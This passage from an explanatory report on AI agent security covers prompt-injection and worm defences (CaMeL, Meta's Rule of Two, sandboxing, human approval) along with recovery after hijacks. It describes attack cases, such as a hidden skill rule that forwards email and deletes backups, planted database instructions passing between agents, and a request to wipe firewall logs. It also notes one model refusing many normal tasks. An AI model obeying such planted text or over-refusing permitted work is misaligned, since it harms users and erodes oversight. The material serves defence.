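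Defenders can stop the attack, however it arrived, by removing the hostile rule, denying it authority over a valuable target, or limiting the damage soon enough. If they can do none of these, they have to keep the attack from reaching many agents. That requires blocking copying between agents, and also blocking either mass triggers or both altered releases and later seeding.

Matsuoka's example is a company that uses the same agent on developers' laptops and for managing its cloud servers. Suppose a popular skill contains a hidden rule telling the agent to watch for emails that mention a certain combination of subjects, forward any it finds, and request the deletion of every code store and backup it can reach. Nothing happens for months, until a routine-looking email about a technical fault mentions those subjects.

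The company could scan every model and skill before installing it, but an attacker could still put the rule in a memory that the agents share. The company could also filter incoming email, but one agent might pass the trigger to another in an internal message. If ordinary software outside the model blocks all bulk deletions, the request fails wherever the rule came from. The company would keep its files, although some agents may still forward the email and need to be cleaned up.

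Removing the system's authority is more practical than removing the hidden rule, though either would work equally well in principle. Removing the rule requires establishing that no model, memory or skill contains one, and nobody has a reliable way to do that. A check on authority only has to decide whether a particular action is allowed. Amazon Q's users had no such protection in 2025. Matsuoka points out that their files survived because of an accidental error in the attacker's code, not because of a limit on what the assistant could delete.

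The check has to run outside the model's control and cover all the ways of performing the action. *The Same Zero* (2026) shows how easily designers can miss one. It tested a check on tool calls in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark in which agents do simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks while reading text that may contain malicious instructions. In the banking tasks, the check reduced successful attacks from 4.3% to 0.5%, and all three attacks that still succeeded changed the user's password. The check also looked for destinations in fields with names such as "recipient" and "to", but AgentDojo's email tool used "recipients", "cc" and "bcc".

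Testers can look for such gaps without writing prompts that trick the model. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a test that inserts the malicious tool call directly, as if an attacker had already hijacked the model, and records whether the outside check blocks it. The result therefore depends mainly on the check rather than on how easily the model is fooled.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) is the best-known design of this kind for language-model agents. The name stands for "capabilities for machine learning", and the idea is close to Hardy's remedy for the Tymshare compiler. CaMeL also builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent's work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

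1. A planning model receives the user's request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program that sets out the whole task, without seeing any emails, files or web pages.
2. Ordinary software, the interpreter, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When a step requires somebody to understand untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a separate reading model, which has no tools. The reading model returns a value in a fixed form, such as an email address.
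4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the people who may read it, and keeps track of which values came from which.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

Suppose the manager of the letting agency asks the assistant to find the plumber's latest email and send him the boiler report. The planning model writes a program with three steps:

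message = the latest email about the boiler

address = the plumber's address, as given in message

send the boiler report to address

In the latest email, the false plumber asks for copies of the tenants' letters. The reading model may be completely deceived, but it can only fill in an address. The program has no step that opens the letters, so it cannot send copies.

The false plumber next gives his own address as the plumber's. The reading model returns it, and the program does have a step that sends a report to that address. But the address is labeled as coming from an outside email, and the agency's policy allows reports to go only to addresses that staff have typed in or saved as contacts, so the interpreter refuses to send the report. It would also refuse if the real plumber had just changed his address and emailed the new one.

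### What CaMeL guarantees and what it leaves open

If the interpreter works correctly, untrusted text can't add a step to the program, but it can still influence which of the planned steps the interpreter runs. If the program pays bills under £500 automatically and refers larger ones to the manager, an attacker can avoid the manager's review by sending a bill for £499.

The fixed program would not be enough without the labels. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with its policy checks switched off, and 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded with one model. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

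The planning model can plan little in advance when a user asks the agent to follow instructions in a file, as one AgentDojo task does. In the rerun without policy checks, the planning model wrote a loop that would carry out whatever instructions the file contained, and two attacks succeeded. CaMeL's designers exclude a similar task from the attacks they set out to stop, because the user has asked the agent to obey the document.

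CaMeL also doesn't guarantee that the reading model's reports are true. Hidden text like Måløy's could still make that model halve the figures in a summary, and no policy would block the summary if it went only to the person who asked for it. A backdoor in the planning model could put a harmful step into the program itself, which only the policy checks could then stop.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen have a related weakness. An attacker can disguise a malicious button as something the agent expects to click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a fake cookie notice got past some of the additional checks the researchers built to catch such disguises.

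### When one protected agent instructs another

An attack can also pass between agents that each run CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three such agents, one to coordinate the work, one to read a database and one to send messages. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, a workplace chat service. Someone had planted an instruction in the database to also email the applicants' details to an outside address.

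The database agent and the coordinator behaved correctly because the planted text never reached their planning models. But the coordinator then included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. As a result, the planted instruction reached the messaging agent's planning model, which added the email to its program. To test the separation of plan and data by itself, the researchers had turned off the data policies, one of which might have blocked the email.

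The proposed remedy is to send instructions and data separately. The coordinator would instruct the messaging agent to send "the provided content" to "the recipient", and the interpreter would pass the actual content and recipient in a form that the agent's planning model can't read. The interpreter would also reject any instruction that contained material from a tool.

They tested both versions on five models, with 949 attacked tasks for each model. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of tasks without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately and none with the new arrangement. The attacks that succeeded against separate CaMeL all crossed from one agent to another in the way described above. All the attacks were fixed in advance, so the low figures don't measure how often an attacker who studied the system would succeed. The guarantee about the plan holds however the attacker words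 the attack, provided the interpreter has no errors.

### How many tasks CaMeL completes

In its original evaluation, CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks with its protection in place, according to Matsuoka. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) calls its performance comparable to that of other agents. Later tests found a much greater loss. *Kairos* (2026), which presents a competing defence, compared several defences on AgentDojo using the same model:

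| Defence | How it works | Successful attacks | Normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 28.3% | 87.0% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 14.4% | 86.3% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text | 30.8% | 83.8% |
| Progent | Checks each tool call against written permissions | 5.4% | 82.1% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the plan first and checks labels | 0.4% | 40.4% |
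| Kairos | Checks actions where the agent meets other systems | 1.3% | 84.6% |

Another comparison, in *SecureClaw* (2026), also comes from researchers testing their own defence. Their adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 normal tasks. Their own system, SecureClaw, let some attacks through but completed 59 of the tasks.

Nikolaou and colleagues, whose work extends CaMeL, completed 49 of the 97 tasks using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The results vary partly because planning without seeing the data is hard. The planning model needs the format of each tool's output in advance, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add it to every tool description before CaMeL worked reasonably well.

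### Meta's Rule of Two

Few companies will rebuild their agents around CaMeL. In October 2025 Meta published a simpler test that a developer can apply to any design. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties:

- A: the agent processes input that may be untrustworthy.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

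An agent should have at most two of these in one session. If it needs all three, it should act only under supervision, such as with a person's approval.

The letting agency's assistant has all three, which is why a single email could make it send out private letters. The agency could remove A by letting the assistant read only mail from known senders. It could remove B by giving the assistant no access to the tenants' letters. Or it could restrict C by requiring somebody to approve any message to an unknown address.

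An agent can also change configuration during a session. In Meta's example, an agent starts with web access but no access to private data. It may later open internal systems if the harness first cuts off its outside communication and doesn't restore it. Then, even if malicious content from the web has hijacked the agent, it can't send the private data out.

The rule addresses the worst consequences of prompt injection but not other dangers. An agent with A and C but no private data could still pass a worm to other agents, and one of them might have access to such data. An agent with B and C could contain a backdoor that is triggered by a date and so needs no untrusted input. Meta says the rule doesn't cover spam, excessive permissions or false information in an agent's answer.

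### Least privilege, sandboxes and approval

The Rule of Two is a special case of least privilege, the old principle that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. Cline's developers ignored this principle when they gave an agent that sorted problem reports a way to reach the tokens for publishing their software. Requiring an agent to log in is not enough to limit what it can do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there.

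Matsuoka recommends dividing an agent's work so that no single run can both read secrets freely and send data anywhere. One agent might read the letting agency's mail and another send replies, with ordinary software checking what passes between them. He also recommends denying bulk deletion by default and keeping backup credentials away from the agents.

Machines can have similar limits, such as the speed check that kept Valasek and Miller from disabling the Jeep's brakes on a motorway. Such a limit has to hold against every sender and every method, but they got around the speed check a year later.

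A sandbox limits the damage when designers can't foresee every action an agent might take. Sandboxing stopped AgentWorm completely, while the worm still succeeded in more than a third of trials with the strictest written warning. But a sandbox protects only what is outside it. If the owner gives the agent a working email account, a hijacked agent can misuse it from inside the sandbox.

Human approval can cover the cases that fixed rules don't, but people get used to pressing "yes". Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly. There seem to be few measurements of how often this happens with agents. The nearest evidence in the AgentWorm study is a single account, from the OpenClaw owner who switched to a weaker setting rather than keep approving commands. It shows that the owner found approvals irritating, but not that anyone approved something harmful.

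Attention would probably fade because almost every reply the manager checks is harmless. Suppose the letting agency's assistant asks her before sending each of its 60 daily replies, and one reply in 2,000 is malicious. On average, she would see a malicious one after 33 working days, having approved about 2,000 harmless ones. If replies to known contacts go out automatically and only three a day go to new addresses, she has three to read instead of 60. This helps only if the dangerous replies are among those three, so the rule for choosing which replies she checks matters as much as her attention.

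She also has to see what the assistant will do. If the model writes the description she approves, a hijacked model can describe a message that leaks data as a reply about a boiler. The harness should therefore show her the real recipient and the complete message.

### Training and filtering the model

Many defences aim to keep the model from being hijacked. Developers train models to ignore instructions in documents, mark the untrusted text, or use a second model to remove suspicious passages. These defences are easier to add to an existing agent than CaMeL is. In the Kairos comparison, the two that change only the prompt had little effect on normal work, but one halved the number of successful attacks and the other didn't reduce it.

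Their protection depends on how a model responds to particular wording, so an attacker can search for wording that works. Researchers from several AI laboratories did this with automated search and human attackers in a test of twelve defences, published in October 2025 and cited by Matsuoka, and broke most of them. Matsuoka notes that this result doesn't show that every outside control fails, and later evidence supports him. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with attacks that adapted to them, and found that fixed tests often overstate protection but that some system-level defences held up.

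Models have nevertheless become much harder to hijack with familiar attacks. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests without CaMeL, the fixed attacks succeeded in 36.1% of tasks with GPT-4.1 and 24.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and none with GPT-5.5. Fable's result should be treated with some caution because it also refused 52 of the 97 normal tasks. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the attacks in the benchmark rather than general resistance.

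Results are less reassuring when the attacker gets several attempts. In *On Task, Off Track*, allowing three attempts instead of one more than doubled the success rates of the best attacks, to 32.4% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.5% against Claude Opus 5. These rates are slightly lower than the 36% and 10% or so expected if the attempts were independent.

As with the malicious wordings for Copilot, even a 1% success rate gives an attacker good odds over many attempts. The chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 63%. To keep that chance below 1%, the success rate per attempt would have to be about one in 10,000. A test with 949 attacks can't establish this, because even if none succeeded, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.4%, which would give an attacker about a 33% chance over 100 attempts.

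A limit on authority doesn't weaken with repeated attempts. If the letting agency's assistant has no access to the bank account, it can't pay anyone, however many emails an attacker sends. Training is still useful alongside such limits because it reduces how often an attacker gets to test them and helps with harms that no permission check can catch, such as a false summary.

### Do the limits make agents useless?

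The obvious objection to tight limits on agents is that they leave people with much of the work they bought the agents to do. The low CaMeL scores are one example. *The Same Zero* gives a more extreme one, a filter that hides tools the agent seems not to need. The filter stopped every attack in the banking tasks but reduced the share of tasks completed from 86.6% to 25.0%. Matsuoka accepts that people will disable or bypass a control that blocks most of their legitimate work.

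Part of the loss comes from weak planning rather than from the limits. Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeL and their own extension of it on 97 tasks. Both systems failed on 22 tasks because the program didn't do what the user wanted, and on another 17 because their security rules blocked the program. A better planning model should reduce the first kind of failure. Peters-Gill and colleagues found some support for this in a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, where CaMeL reduced task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest.

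Looser designs reduce task success less. In the Kairos comparison, Progent lowered it by about five percentage points and Kairos by about two, though both let more attacks through than CaMeL did. That may be a reasonable trade-off for many companies, especially if they forbid the few actions that would be disastrous. The letting agency, for example, loses little by never allowing its assistant to send all the tenants' letters at once.

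These replies are weakest for agents that can run any command. *INFUSE* adapted two of the defences to agents that work through a command line. Progent reduced the number of completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models where this was measured. A check modelled on CaMeL reduced it by less but left attack success about the same. The researchers caution that the results apply to their own adaptations. Still, there are many ways to delete a file or send data from a command line, and a list of permitted commands that covers all of a programmer's normal work will probably allow some of them.

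Limiting what such an agent's commands can reach may be more practical. A coding assistant can work on a disposable copy of a project, with no passwords and no open connection to the Internet. It can then run almost any command, and a programmer reviews the changes before they enter the real project. The assistant can no longer publish the software by itself, so somebody has to do it.

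## Containing an outbreak and recovering control

Limits on a system's authority reduce the harm it can do if hijacked, but its owner still has to stop the attack from spreading, shut the attacker out, and return the system to service without letting the attacker back in.

### A response in order

Suppose the letting agency has grown to ten offices, each with its own assistant. The assistants email one another and share a store of notes about tradespeople. Three of them have started sending tenants' letters to the false plumber. A sensible response would go roughly like this:

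1. The agency disconnects all ten assistants from email and from each other. It includes the seven that seem healthy, because it can't yet tell which are infected.
2. From a computer that no assistant could reach, it revokes every password and token the assistants held. It doesn't issue new ones yet, since a hijacked assistant could steal those too.
3. It freezes the shared store and stops automatic updates, in case either is delivering the attack.
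4. It copies the logs, memories and settings before anyone changes them.
5. It rebuilds all ten assistants from copies that it has reason to think are clean.
6. It reconnects one office with new credentials, watches it for a few days, and then reconnects the others.

Defenders still need the second step after they disconnect the assistants, because an attacker can use a stolen token from his own computer, as happened after the Nx attack.

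Preserving evidence can conflict with acting quickly. Restarting a device may remove malware that exists only in its working memory, but it also destroys the best record of what the malware was doing. If people are in danger, stopping the machine takes priority over preserving evidence.

Logs are useful only if the attacker couldn't change them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, recommends running agents where they can't write to logs. It gives the example of an agent that installs security updates on company computers. A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because it has permission to write almost anywhere.

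### What to reset besides the model

An agent can carry an attack in many places outside its model. Matsuoka lists memory, document stores that the agent searches, records of earlier tasks, start-up files, tool descriptions, skills, plugins and hooks (settings that run a command when some event occurs). The table applies this to the letting agency.

| Part | What may remain there | How to reset it |
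|---|---|---|
| Model and adapters | A backdoor | Reinstall from a trusted source, or change model if the source is in doubt |
| Memory and task records | The "standing arrangement" with the plumber | Restore an older version and check later entries by hand |
| Start-up files | An order that loads at every session | Replace with a reviewed copy |
| Skills, plugins and tool descriptions | Malicious instructions or code | Remove all of them and reinstall only those in use |
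| Hooks and other settings | A command that restarts the attack | Return to reviewed defaults |
| Credentials | Copies in the attacker's hands; accounts he has added | Revoke, replace, and delete unknown accounts |
| Shared stores and mailboxes | Text that another agent will retrieve | Clean before any agent reconnects |

Suppose the agency does all of this except for the shared store. On Monday an assistant looks up the plumber's phone number, and its harness retrieves the infected note along with the number. The model follows the note, saves it in its new memory and copies it into messages to the other offices. Within days the same outbreak recurs without a new email from outside.

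Careful cleaning is unlikely to catch everything. If staff clean each of the seven parts correctly 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they have about a 70% chance (0.95⁷) of fully cleaning one assistant and less than a 3% chance (0.95⁷⁰) of fully cleaning all ten. Rebuilding everything from one reviewed copy avoids most of these chances to make a mistake, but an error in that copy would reach every office.

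The latest backup may also be infected. If the agency keeps backups for 30 days and the false plumber's note has been in memory for 90 days, no clean copy of the memory exists. Matsuoka also warns that a normal restoration could bring back a dormant attack.

### The tools of recovery are tools of mass control

A company that wants to repair 100,000 devices quickly needs a way to change the software on all of them. An attacker who gains control of that mechanism can reach every device without a worm. A remote stop carries the same risk, as do the administrator accounts that control both mechanisms. Subaru's shared server was a weakness for this reason, but it also made a quick repair possible.

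Removing these powers would leave the company dependent on owners, and the Jeep recall took two years to reach nearly everyone. The usual answer is to keep the powers but make them harder to misuse.

| Control | How it helps | How it can fail | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed updates | Devices refuse software that lacks the maker's digital signature | An attacker steals the signing key or gets code into the official release | The maker must guard the key for as long as the devices last; losing it may make repairs impossible |
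| Approval by two people | One stolen login or dishonest employee can't command the fleet | Both people believe the same false report, or the server doesn't enforce the rule | Delay, and two qualified people on call at all hours |
| Staged release | A bad update reaches a few devices first | A dormant rule does nothing until every device has it | Urgent repairs arrive later |
| Local physical stop | It works without a network, and a remote attacker can't disable it | Nobody is nearby, or the button only sends a request to the hijacked computer | Extra hardware on every machine, and passers-by may press it |
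| Offline backups | An attacker can't delete them through the network | They may already contain the attack | Staff time, and the loss of work done since the last copy |

A signature shows who released an update but doesn't show that the update is safe. Amazon's own release process distributed the altered version of Amazon Q, so a valid signature from Amazon would not have protected anyone. A second person reading the change might have noticed the planted instruction.

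Staged release has the most awkward drawback, because it delays good updates as much as bad ones. If a company sends an update to 1% of its 100,000 devices and waits four days, a malicious update reaches only about 1,000 of them, provided somebody notices the problem during the wait. But if the update is a repair, an outbreak that doubles every two days will quadruple while the other 99,000 devices wait. A company therefore needs to decide before an emergency who may shorten the wait, and an attacker will try to impersonate that person.

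For office software, it seems reasonable to let one person stop everything but require two people to restart it, though the same rule would be dangerous for a fleet of taxis. If someone stops office software by mistake, people lose a few hours of work, but a mistaken restart could renew the outbreak.

### Why "off" may be unsafe

A drone that loses motor power in flight falls, and a standing humanoid robot that loses power may topple onto someone. A driverless car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway puts its passengers in danger from the traffic behind.

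Engineers of automated vehicles therefore aim for a minimal-risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. The right state depends on the surroundings. A car might pull onto the hard shoulder, but if it can no longer steer reliably, stopping in its lane may be its best option. By analogy, a drone should land somewhere clear, and a humanoid should sit down before its motors switch off.

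Reaching such a state requires working sensors, steering and brakes. After a takeover, the main computer may not be trustworthy, so the equipment that stops the machine has to work without it. That equipment also has to ignore an attacker's false alarms, or the attacker can use the safety stop to halt a fleet.

Something like this happened in Wuhan, China, without an attacker. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go taxis stopped on the roads, and police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). Caixin Global (2026) reports that the suspected failure triggered safety stops, that some passengers were stranded on an expressway, and that there were minor collisions but no injuries. Some passengers were stuck for up to two hours (Gioino, Fortune, 2026).

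### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

The best-documented case of many driverless cars stopping together was not an attack either. It happened when a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a junction with dark lights as one where everyone must stop and take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote worker and waits for the reply before going.

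This worked for the first few hours. In a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) explains that requests far exceeded their usual number from about 5 p.m. and that replies slowed. Cars waited at dark junctions and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

A queue like this can grow quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 workers each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total. If 60 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait 15 minutes. The stopped cars also block others, which may then need help too. Waymo wouldn't tell the city how many remote workers it has for each car, so outsiders can't estimate when its queue would start to grow.

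Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority, writes that "over 1500" robotaxis stalled, which seems to confuse stops with cars. Waymo's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

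The small share of cars that didn't recover still caused serious trouble. SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes at least once, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

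Waymo also had to recover its cars in stages, first directing them to pull over and park, then bringing them back to its depots in waves. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a street might require moving particular cars first. A system that treats each car separately may handle this badly.

All this happened while Waymo still controlled its cars and could trust its messages to them. After a takeover, it might have to stop the fleet without knowing which cars would follow the command, and the same few remote workers and tow trucks would have to deal with the result.

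Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. That should shorten the queue. But the marker changes the behavior of many cars at once, so Waymo has to protect it much as it would protect an update.

### Clean-up by internet providers

Nobody manages home cameras and television boxes as a group, but internet providers can see which customer an infected address belongs to. Engadget reports that Anthropic wants providers to respond to AI worms by warning customers and limiting their connection to a short list of safe sites.

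The main evidence for this comes from Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*. They studied Mirai malware infections with a European internet provider that had several million customers. Between November 2017 and April 2018, they randomly divided 123 infected customers into three groups. The provider quarantined one group, allowing access to only 41 sites and showing a web page that explained what to do. It emailed the same advice to the second group and told the third nothing for 14 days.

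| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No warning | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

The 92% figure is therefore based on only 40 people, and about three-quarters of infections disappeared even when customers received no warning. Quarantine's benefit was about 18 percentage points, but with groups this small, the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 33 points. An earlier group of 97 quarantined customers, who were not randomly assigned, reached 88%.

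Mirai was also unusually easy to remove, because restarting a device was enough. When Çetin and colleagues restarted seven infected devices in the laboratory, the malware stopped running on all of them. When they reconnected the devices to the Internet, six caught Mirai again, on average within 2 to 47 minutes. Yet only five of the 97 quarantined customers were reinfected over the following five months, and the researchers could not explain the difference. They expect lower clean-up rates for malware that survives a restart.

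Many customers misunderstood the problem. About a third of those in quarantine ran a virus scanner on their computer, which doesn't help an infected camera. But around 40% of quarantined customers said they had disconnected a device, compared with 7.5% of those who only got an email. Quarantine evidently got people to act, even when they didn't know exactly what was wrong.

Quarantine can slow a worm only if the provider finds the infections. If the number of new victims is proportional to the time a device stays infected, cutting that time from 66 hours to 26 would lower a reproduction number of 2 to about 0.8, and the outbreak would shrink. This estimate is rough because both times are medians. However, the provider's source of reports included only about a tenth of the infected addresses that the researchers could see on a given day. If the provider quarantined only a tenth of infected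 customers, the reproduction number would fall only to about 1.9.

Quarantine might have an extra benefit against a worm like the Toronto one, because it would cut a hijacked camera off from the machine that runs its model. Nobody seems to have tested this.

Providers have little reason to pay for any of it. In the earlier group, 18 of the 97 customers complained that they couldn't work, and five threatened to cancel their contracts. Çetin and colleagues suggest that governments may have to make providers partly responsible for infections on their networks.

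### What the rules require

UN Regulation 155, which applies in the European Union, Japan and other places that have adopted it, requires a carmaker to show that it has a system for managing cyber risks before a new type of car can be approved. The system must also cover cars already on the road. The regulation's list of threats includes the carmaker's servers, which were the weak point at Kia and Subaru. Carmakers must deal with threats within a "reasonable" time, but the regulation sets no number of days. The regulation does not apply in the United States, and it does not cover robots, drones or office agents.

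The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most other products with software in them, including robots. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72. It must also inform affected users. A flaw that researchers have demonstrated only on their own devices doesn't trigger this duty, so UniPwn and UniBLEed would not have triggered it on the published evidence. The Act's broader requirements for secure design and repairs apply only from December 2027. Cars covered by the EU's vehicle approval rules are exempt, and services that run entirely on a provider's servers generally fall outside the Act.

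Britain has banned easily guessable default passwords on connected consumer devices since April 2024. The ban removes the weakness that Mirai mainly relied on, but it doesn't cover the older cameras and television boxes already in people's homes. It also doesn't stop attacks that use software flaws instead of passwords.

For AI agents, there is mostly advice. The six-agency guidance of May 2026 advises organisations to test how they would contain and recover from a hijacked agent, keep earlier versions they can return to, and expand an agent's access in stages. It also advises using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data, a condition the letting agency's assistant would not meet. The guidance is not binding, and it is written for governments, critical infrastructure and industry rather than people who run OpenClaw on a computer at home. Australia's Digital Transformation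 Agency has a standard for government bodies that includes "kill switches" and a return to the last known safe state.
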